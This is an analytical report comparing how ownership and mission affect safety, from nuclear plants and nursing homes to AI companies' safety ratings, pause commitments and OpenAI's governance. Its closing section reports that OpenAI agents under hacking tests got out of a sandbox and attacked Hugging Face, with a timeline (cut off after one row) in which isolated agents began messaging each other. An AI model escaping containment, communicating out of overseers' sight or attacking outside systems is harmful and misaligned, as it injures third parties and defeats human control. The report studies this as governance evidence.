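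A reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown, and some of the faults that cause shutdowns could also endanger the public. Hausman (2011) noted in an earlier version of the paper that supporters of the sales had expected the buyers to work hard to avoid costly shutdowns. A utility with regulated prices had less to lose, because it could often recover its costs from customers even when a plant ran badly.

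The buyers may also have been better operators for reasons unrelated to profit. Companies that bought several reactors could share expertise between them, and Hausman's comparison can't easily separate this benefit from the change in incentives. Most of the utilities that sold reactors were themselves investor-owned, so the study doesn't compare profit with a public mission. Government inspectors and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nonprofit funded by the industry, monitored every plant before and after the sales, and profit might have had a different effect without that oversight.

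No American reactor melted down during this period, so the study had to measure safety by less serious problems. A company could have fewer minor faults and still neglect a rare fault. But nuclear engineers have decades of experience tracing how small faults lead to large accidents, so minor faults are a reasonable guide to safety.

### Public utilities

Government agencies have no shareholders, and many run the same kinds of facility as private companies. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied how well agencies and companies obeyed two American environmental laws. Their sample included 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act, and 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act. They controlled for location, earlier violations, local incomes and some characteristics of each facility.

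| Violation | Publicly owned facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of air-pollution rules | 9% more likely |
| Serious breach of air-pollution rules | 20% more likely |
| Breaches of drinking-water health rules | 14% more |
| Failures to test or report water quality | 29% more |

Violations were rare, so the percentages make the differences look larger than they are. A public water utility would commit about one extra health violation every 50 years and one extra testing or reporting violation every five or six years. Konisky and Teodoro consider the second kind a better test of management, since a utility may break a health rule only because its river is dirty.

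They attribute the gap to the incentives of public managers. A private utility can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but a public manager needs politicians to approve higher charges. Penalties are also less of a threat to public managers, because a fine on a city's water department falls on the city's own residents and no regulator will close the only water supply. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals that broke air pollution rules were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones.

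Public agencies may also have taken on places that private companies did not want, with older pipes or poorer residents, and the adjustments may have missed some of this. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that had to report under the Clean Air Act, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the hospital sample, 82% of hospitals were private, but fewer than a third of American hospitals are for-profit, so many of the private ones must be nonprofits. The hospital data therefore compare government hospitals with a mix of nonprofit and for-profit ones, and do not show how owners with a mission differ from owners seeking profit.

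### Challenger and Columbia

NASA, the American space agency, has a public mission and no shareholders. Its space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The presidential Rogers Commission learned that, the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against it because they feared that rubber seals would fail in the cold. NASA officials objected to the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The commission also criticised NASA for straining to reach 24 flights a year.

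In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and engineers had asked for images of the damage, but managers did not pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers were under pressure to finish part of the International Space Station by February 2004. It concluded that NASA's culture and organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had.

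NASA depended on Congress for money, and a late programme was harder to defend, so its schedule created some of the same pressure as a profit target does in a business. Thiokol also wanted to keep a valuable customer, so the profit motive was present in the first accident too. The two accidents show that an organisation without shareholders can overrule its safety staff to meet a deadline, and can repeat the mistake 17 years after a public inquiry into it. They can't show whether a private operator would have been safer.

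### Does ownership matter most when buyers are weak?

Contract-failure theory predicts that ownership should matter most where customers cannot judge quality or go elsewhere. Nursing homes fit this description. Many residents are frail or have dementia. Gupta and colleagues note that patients tend to enter the nearest home and that published quality ratings have little effect on their choice. They also cite research in which private equity increased nurse availability in homes with strong competition and reduced it in homes with little.

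*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* divided 10,168 homes into five price groups and compared six kinds of quality in each. Nonprofit homes scored higher in 23 of the 30 comparisons. The significant differences were mainly among cheaper homes, and there were none in the most expensive fifth. This fits the theory if people who can pay more are also better able to shop around. But an expensive home has more money to spend on care, which could close the gap even if customers didn't shop around. Price and ownership together explained only about 3% of the variation in quality.

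Other results fit less well.

| People at risk | Can they judge safety? | Can they go elsewhere? | Who did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home residents in the United States | Poorly | Seldom | Nonprofit homes, on average |
| Nursing-home residents in Sweden | Poorly | Sometimes | No significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit |
| Heart-attack patients | Hardly at all | Rarely, in an emergency | For-profit hospitals on deaths, nonprofits on readmissions |
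| Households that drink tap water | Hardly at all | No | Private utilities |
| People who live near a reactor | Hardly at all | Only by moving | Owners who sold power at market prices |

The Swedish result comes from *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*. Local councils in Sweden pay for most of this care, and a council that buys it for hundreds of people may be harder to cheat than a single resident. That would make the result consistent with the theory, but nobody has tested this explanation on these data. Tap water is a more serious problem for the theory. Households can't taste most contaminants or change supplier, so the theory predicts that private owners will do worse, but they did better.

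The idea that quality must be hard to see also has weak support. Comondore and colleagues found the clearest difference in staffing, which is easy to count. A home can openly spend less on staff if its residents have no practical way to leave.

A better explanation for most of these results is that profit-seeking owners respond more strongly to the financial cost of causing harm. Private water companies feared fines, and independent reactor owners feared shutdowns. Factories polluted more when their parent companies no longer risked paying for clean-up, and injuries rose less in states where they cost employers more. Nursing homes could cut staff without losing much revenue, because the government paid for most of the care regardless of quality. If this is right, a profit-seeking company may be safer than a public one when inspectors can find lapses and make them expensive, and more dangerous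 when lapses cost little. The explanation is attractive partly because it was made to fit these studies, so it needs testing on other industries.

### How far the results apply to AI

On this account, AI companies are more like nursing homes than nuclear plants, because the harm an AI model does to strangers is often hard to trace and seldom leads to a penalty. A dangerous model can also keep earning money, whereas a reactor that shuts down for safety stops earning. This supports the worry about profit, but only for dangers that regulators don't yet check.

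The studies provide much less evidence on whether a mission would help. Those on pollution and liability come closest to diffuse risk, since the victims are neighbours rather than customers, but neither Akey and Appel nor Shive and Forster compared anything other than businesses. In this section, only the study of power plants under the Clean Air Act compares owners without a profit motive with private owners on a danger to strangers, and the owners without a profit motive did worse. But city power plants are a poor model for the OpenAI Foundation, because their managers must ask politicians for money and the Foundation has plenty.

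OpenAI and Anthropic also differ from the nonprofits in the health studies, because both have raised money from investors who expect a return. The nearest equivalent may be a nonprofit nursing home that hires a for-profit company to manage it. Comondore and colleagues suspected that such homes behave differently from other nonprofits, but the studies they reviewed lacked the data to test this.

The feared harms are also rare, which makes differences between owners hard to detect. Devereaux and colleagues needed about 38 million patients to detect a 2% difference in deaths. If seven AI companies each operated for five years without a catastrophe, their record would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any annual risk per company from zero to about 8%. If profit-driven companies had a 2% annual risk and mission-driven companies had a 1% risk, researchers would need about 2,300 combined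 years of operation from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers can study smaller failures instead, as Hausman did. Nuclear engineers know which minor faults tend to come before major ones. AI developers have little experience of this kind, and their products change every few months. A company whose chatbot gives few offensive answers may be no better than its rivals at keeping a model from helping someone build a weapon.

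Findings about changes in financial pressure may be the most useful for AI, because they don't depend on classifying a company as profit-driven or mission-driven. Care got worse when private equity funds bought homes that were already for-profit, and injuries were more common when companies barely met their earnings forecasts. If the same pressure affects Alphabet and Meta, which are both listed companies, they would shorten safety testing or delay safety hiring most often in quarters when they are close to missing a forecast. Outsiders could check this if the companies published how long they tested each model and how much they spent on safety every quarter.

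## AI companies compared: safety ratings and kept promises

AI companies rarely publish how long they test a model or how much they spend on safety, so outsiders have to judge them mainly by what they do disclose. The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

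### How the institute grades companies

The institute's staff chose 37 indicators in six domains and collected evidence on them until June 3, 2026. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own documents, and the rest came from benchmark results, news reports and other researchers. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

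Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F against written standards rather than against the other companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4 for an A down to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed or whether another panel would have reversed a small gap between companies.

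| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
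| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company earned better than a D+ for "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could match or outdo people and escape their control.

### The lead of the companies with guardians

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with mission guardians, average 2.47, while the other seven average 0.93. If chance alone decided the ranking, those two would take the top two places one time in 36, so the result is some evidence that companies with a mission take more care.

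But OpenAI's score is closer to that of Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary listed company, than to that of Anthropic, the other company with a guardian. OpenAI is 0.27 ahead of DeepMind and 0.38 behind Anthropic.

Some of the lead could be circular, because one indicator in the governance domain rewards a legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, and we want to measure the effect of that structure. But if we recalculate from the published letter grades without the entire governance domain, the gap between the two groups falls only from 1.60 to 1.53, so credit for legal structure explains very little of it.

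Giving companies credit for disclosure is a bigger problem. The institute admits that it is hard to tell whether a company is doing little about safety or just not disclosing what it does. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of them is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places.

The grades for current harms depend less on companies' written policies, because they include safety benchmarks and known incidents. OpenAI and DeepMind both got a C. Meta has published a safety framework but got a D-, lower than the C- given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published one. A company's written plans are evidently a poor guide to how its products behave today, though they may matter more for dangers that haven't appeared yet.

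A company's country also matters, as the four companies without a published framework are all Chinese or French. Chinese developers must follow binding rules on security assessments and the labelling of AI content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, so they have less reason to publish voluntary promises. The gap between companies with guardians and those without falls from 1.54 to 1.14 when only the five American-owned companies are compared. Chance alone would put the two with guardians in the top two places one time in ten.

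A company's wealth explains its score less than one might expect. Alphabet's wealth may help DeepMind pay for testing, but Meta is also very rich and scores half as much as Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute, which produced the ratings, also campaigns on AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 against building superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. The panel may therefore favour companies that talk about catastrophe as it does, Anthropic in particular. But the reviewers also criticised Anthropic's military work and called its plans for controlling advanced AI inadequate.

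The index's whistleblowing scores leave less room for graders' sympathies. The institute's staff scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points taken mostly from international standards. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and none of the other five got more than 1.0. Among the top four, having guardians made no visible difference. A decent policy also doesn't guarantee that whistleblowers are treated well, since reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta fell short of their policies. Meta did worst of the three, because it had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

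### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about dangers, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them.

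| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 20 each | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% |

The order of the top four companies means little, because each is only one indicator away from the next and the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments. Anthropic also got four of its points for labelling AI-generated images and sound, because companies whose models produced neither passed those indicators automatically.

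Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute examine their models, and only those two had tested for every risk on the White House's list. A mission might produce this kind of extra care. But neither company had shown that it gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, had shown this.

Scores differ more between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, than between companies with and without a mission. The forum's six members took the top six places. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two members with mission guardians, average 82%, the other four members 71%, and the ten non-members 41%. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped. Its members also receive a lot of attention and have enough staff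 to write detailed reports. Inflection, a public benefit corporation with no mission guardian, scored only 36.7%, although Microsoft had hired away most of its staff by then.

The study scores companies on public evidence, so a low score does not prove a broken promise. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, for example, but a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether signing changed what the companies did. Most of the promises were also fairly easy to keep, and none required a company to hold back a product that was ready to sell.

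### The retreat from pause commitments

A promise to pause could be very expensive for a company to keep. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned theirs. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards. DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause promised in earlier versions of its framework.

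Meanwhile, some of the same companies were calling for restraint. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause. But none offered to go first. They wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms everybody could verify.

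This is evidence against the idea that a mission makes a company keep a promise that puts it at a competitive disadvantage. As an illustration, suppose 90% of profit-driven companies would weaken such a promise under this much competition, and that a mission halves the chance to 45%. Two companies with missions would then both weaken their promises about 20% of the time (45% × 45%), compared with 81% (90% × 90%) if the mission made no difference. Since OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened theirs, the evidence would favour "no difference" by four to one. But the two companies watch each other and face the same rivals, so they hardly count as separate tests, and the true ratio would be nearer two to one. That is a reason to have less confidence in missions, but not enough to dismiss them.

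Fear of falling behind seems to explain the retreat better than lack of money does, since Google and Meta retreated too and neither was short of money. This also weakens the idea that a mission restrains a company until money runs short.

The motive behind the retreat is harder to determine, because a company would rewrite its promise in much the same way whether it feared losing sales or feared a less careful rival. The distinction may not matter much to the public, since neither motive kept the original promise in place.

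The comparison also leaves out companies that never promised much. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no pause rules to weaken, yet they have the lowest grades for safety frameworks. The reviewers still consider Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine, but one of them thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by making it easier for other companies to make their promises conditional. If so, a company with a mission can do unusual damage by giving up a promise that others had copied.

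### Google DeepMind

DeepMind is a poor example of a company driven purely by profit. After Google bought it in 2014, its founders spent years trying to regain some independence. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on a biography of Demis Hassabis, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a separation. Their lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to persuade Google.

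Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google's parent, Alphabet, called off the negotiations with DeepMind in April 2021. According to the report, DeepMind's leaders had proposed a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

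DeepMind's founders wanted protection from its owner, which refused, so its score of 2.01 may reflect their values more than Alphabet's. The score may also reflect Alphabet's money, since a rich parent company can shelter a laboratory from the market for as long as it chooses. Hassabis told Axios that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning revenue. OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, was testing advertisements at the time.

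Google's interests have also conflicted with its promises. In 2018, after staff protested about a military contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed the promise in February 2025. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes a "very public fight" between DeepMind and its own employees over defence contracts.

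Google dropped its weapons pledge, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use, so the change does not distinguish Google from companies with guardians. Anthropic later gave up a Pentagon contract over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which is a clearer sign of restraint than any published principle. Whether military work endangers the public depends on the use, and people who put safety first disagree about it.

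The index's reviewers noticed a gap between Hassabis's warnings about AI and Google's political conduct. One reviewer called Google "largely uncooperative on policy". The reviewers also could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They made a similar complaint about OpenAI, whose leaders can override its internal safety advisers.

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Several engineers told Fortune they feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

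The index's evidence stops two months before the change, so later editions will offer a rough test of what kept DeepMind's score up. If it was the founders' values, the score should now start to fall relative to OpenAI's. If it was Google's money and concern for its reputation, the score should hold. Kavukcuoglu says the mission has not changed.

### Meta and xAI

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Neither company gained or lost a mission guardian in that time, so that does not explain why their scores changed.

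Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg still controls most of the votes, published a new safety framework in April 2026. It sorts models into three levels of danger for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The reviewers praised its analysis of how disasters might happen, but complained that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds and that the board had no power over model releases.

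The reviewers connected Meta's new interest in extreme risks with a change in its leadership. New laws are another possible cause, because California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and European deadlines were close. Either way, an ordinary company under one man's control can become more careful without changing its legal form. Meta started from a low base, though, and its grade for current harms was still a D-, partly because of a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety.

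According to the Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk's xAI began in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, a month later. Its charter gave it the purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". xAI quietly gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024 but kept claiming it in court for at least another year, including in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The institute's own July 2025 list also wrongly described xAI as a benefit corporation.

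The Nevada status that xAI gave up was stronger on paper than Delaware's. The Future of Life Institute noted in that 2025 list that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that strays from its mission. But a company can escape this duty by ceasing to be a benefit corporation, as xAI did after 13 months, and hardly anyone noticed. This suggests that a public purpose does little to bind a founder who controls the company and no longer wants that purpose.

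By 2026 xAI had a failing grade of 0.65. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company's framework defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but gives nobody clear authority to act when a model comes close to causing one. Its F for current harms followed reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children on a large scale. 2026 was also the first year xAI did not return the institute's survey, which may explain part of the fall in its grade.

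### DeepSeek and Mistral

The two lowest scores belong to DeepSeek and Mistral, which both say they have aims beyond profit. DeepSeek's founder says he is pursuing artificial general intelligence, and Mistral wants businesses and governments to control their own AI. Their scores show that a purpose besides profit is not enough to earn a good safety rating, but they are not evidence against a safety mission, because neither aim is about protecting the public from harm.

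DeepSeek, which scored 0.47, has no published framework or whistleblowing policy. It has signed general safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese state research institute, which one reviewer thought too generic to matter much. But it publishes its models' weights and copies saved partway through training, which helps outside researchers study the models.

Mistral came last, with 0.33. It has signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, under which developers are meant to set out the level of risk they would find intolerable, but it has published no framework that does so. Reviewers also thought its leaders consistently played down extreme risks.

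Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It said its customers can adapt these models and add whatever safety controls they need, and that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everybody. The concern about concentrated power is reasonable, and a rater that gave it more weight might have ranked the companies differently. The complaint about open models explains less of the score, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release them and both got a C- for current harms, where Mistral got an F. A company can also publish a safety framework for an open model. Customers who add controls for their own purposes have no more reason than Mistral does to protect people who are not customers.

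### What nine companies can show

The companies with guardians did best in both comparisons. A sample of nine is enough to show a difference this large and consistent, but not to explain much about its cause. If Anthropic and OpenAI count as a single case because of their shared origins, chance alone would put that case first one time in eight, so the result is not very surprising.

The harder problem is selection, because people choose which companies to found and work for. When the Google scientist Jeff Dean left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, he said it might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". So someone willing to give up profit left Google for a public benefit corporation. If many people do the same, companies with missions will look more careful even if their legal form doesn't restrain anyone.

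Companies can also leave the mission group when the mission becomes inconvenient. Counting xAI by its 2023 form would put it in that group with Anthropic and OpenAI. The group's average would then fall from 2.47 to 1.86, and its lead over the others from 1.54 to 0.88. The smaller lead matters to legislators because it reflects how companies turn out after adopting a public purpose, including those that later drop it, but three companies are still a small sample.

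The institute's choice of companies introduces another bias, because it picks them mainly for the strength of their models. A developer that held back its products for safety until it fell well behind would eventually drop out of the index, and its caution would not appear in the averages. This could hide the benefit of a mission if companies with missions are the most likely to hold back.

Within these limits, the comparisons suggest that knowing a company's mission helps a little in predicting its safety grades. Someone who knew only that Anthropic was a leading American developer could guess its grades more accurately after learning its mission. Learning OpenAI's mission would barely help, because its grades are close to DeepMind's.

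Better evidence would come from a company that changed its legal form but kept the same staff, products and rivals. OpenAI came close when it reorganised in October 2025. It still had a C+ in the December 2025 edition of the index, which already took the change into account, and fell to a C in July 2026. But its July score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since December. Those additions could easily explain such a small drop.

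## OpenAI: from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI has had three legal forms since 2015, but its stated mission has hardly changed. We can therefore ask at each step what a company that wanted profit would have done, and what one that put its mission first would have done. Sometimes the answer is the same, and then we can learn little about motive from the episode.

### A charity that needed billions

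Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The founding fits the mission motive much better than the profit motive, because people who mainly wanted to get rich would be unlikely to have chosen a legal form that bars them from taking the profits. The 2018 charter also fits the mission motive. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, although this required no sacrifice at the time because no project was close.

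By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations could never pay for the computing power they needed, and they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI would have sought investors whether it was pursuing profit or its mission, so the terms it offered them are better evidence of its motive. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, under which the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The agreement also capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

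Someone who cared only about profit would have had little reason to offer such terms. But the cap was high. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, so a person who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the nonprofit got any surplus. The cap would matter if OpenAI came to dominate the economy, which was the case its founders said they worried about, but it did almost nothing to reduce investors' interest in ordinary profits before then.

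### Altman's dismissal and return

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after the revolt by staff and investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The dismissal is evidence that the directors did not simply serve investors, because a board that wanted profit would probably have kept a chief executive whose company was gaining value so quickly.

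Accounts of why OpenAI's board fired Altman differ. Stokel-Walker reports that the independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, while Fried and Reiter see safety as part of the dispute. The review is more direct evidence because its lawyers interviewed the people involved, but OpenAI commissioned it after Altman's return and published only a summary.

The two accounts may be compatible. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about a company's models, so a board that stops believing him can no longer judge whether the models are safe, even if no particular model alarms it. Fried and Reiter's example, in which the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards, would fit both accounts. But nobody has shown that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous product.

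### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a group of critics named after its open letter against the plan.

A profit motive predicts this proposal, because investors pay more for a company that nobody can order to give up revenue. OpenAI argued that its mission needed more capital than investors would provide under the old structure. That could justify lifting the cap on returns, but it is a weaker reason for removing the nonprofit's power over safety.

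OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had begun a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to help. The open letter's signatories, who included academics and AI experts, urged both officials to keep the nonprofit in control. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California separately in April 2025. OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable work.

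On May 5, 2025, OpenAI backed down and announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Page Hedley, a former employee who had signed the open letter, told Frazier that this had "little impact" on the critics' concerns. A week later Hedley and a smaller group wrote to the attorneys general again. They objected that the new plan would remove the cap on investors' profits, and that the company's leaders might no longer have to put the mission ahead of profit, which the old subsidiary's operating agreement had required.

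The law explains the reversal better than the mission does. OpenAI's leaders already knew their mission when they proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and they changed their minds only after talks with officials who could take them to court. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI began as a charity, so the founders' choice in 2015 gave outsiders a right to restrain the company ten years later, whatever its leaders wanted.

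### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake that CalMatters (2025) put at $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI therefore still depends heavily on one of its largest shareholders.

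The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors comes from a special class of shares, not from its 26%. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's statement contain much the same conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all.
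- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, although he may attend the company's board meetings. Within a year, at least one other director must also sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must publish a report every year on its progress towards the mission.
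- The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

The rule on safety decisions answers part of the critics' second objection and is much stricter than ordinary PBC law. Even the Foundation's own financial interest should not count in these decisions, since the Foundation is a shareholder too.

The protections still have gaps. Neither document defines a "safety and security" issue, so directors could treat the timing of a launch as a commercial matter. The Foundation's board may also choose to give up its special shares. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duty to the mission, but the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

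Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 of the commitments in September 2026 and rated five as kept, eight as presumably kept and three as possibly broken. The other four were only partly met, impossible to check or not yet due. The three possibly broken commitments were to consider only the mission on safety matters, to give the Foundation enough resources, and to have a mostly independent board. These are the critics' own verdicts, but the large number of presumptions supports what Ellen Aprill, the scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker, which is that companies like OpenAI have to publish so little that outsiders can hardly tell how well anyone governs them.

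### Who can stop a release

Altman or a delegate decides on each release unless the Foundation's committee steps in. A group of employees assesses the model under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and advises on the decision.

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's testimony in May 2026 has since provided some. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

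These delays are the best evidence that OpenAI's mission guardian restrains it. The public did not know about them at the time, so OpenAI did not gain a reputation for caution from them then. But Kolter was testifying in a case in which appearing to have strong oversight helped OpenAI. Outsiders also don't know when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what the committee was worried about. A two-day delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence of restraint than a two-month delay to fix a dangerous model.

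The overlap between the two boards makes such interventions harder, because nearly all the Foundation's directors are also responsible for the company's revenue. The heads of Nubank and BNY, two customers important enough for OpenAI to profile on its website, joined both boards in July. But in September, about a month before the attorneys general's deadline, the Foundation appointed a safety researcher who, like Kolter, is not a director of the company.

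Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely. If he meant it literally, he left out the Foundation's most important job, which is to oversee the company.

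The grants also give the Foundation a reason to want a higher share price. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If holding back a model reduced the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the $1 billion minimum it has promised to spend in a year. A director could sincerely believe that curing diseases with that money would do more for humanity than a slightly safer model would. The attorneys general's rule forbids this reasoning in safety decisions, but enforcing it would require evidence of what directors were thinking.

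### What the jury decided in Musk's lawsuit

Kolter and Taylor were witnesses in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, who had left OpenAI and later founded its rival xAI, accused the company and Altman of abandoning the founding mission for commercial gain and sought $150 billion. OpenAI argued that a traditional nonprofit could not have raised enough capital, and that Musk himself had supported a commercial structure.

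*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, then dismissed the case. Musk would have lost on this ground even if every accusation had been true, so the verdict is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept its mission.

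### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later OpenAI disclosed the most serious safety failure in its history. It had been testing the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet (City & State PA (2026)). The AI agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's reports and news coverage.

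| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that should have been isolated from each other begin to exchange messages. An OpenAI team notices that month but does not understand the significance. |
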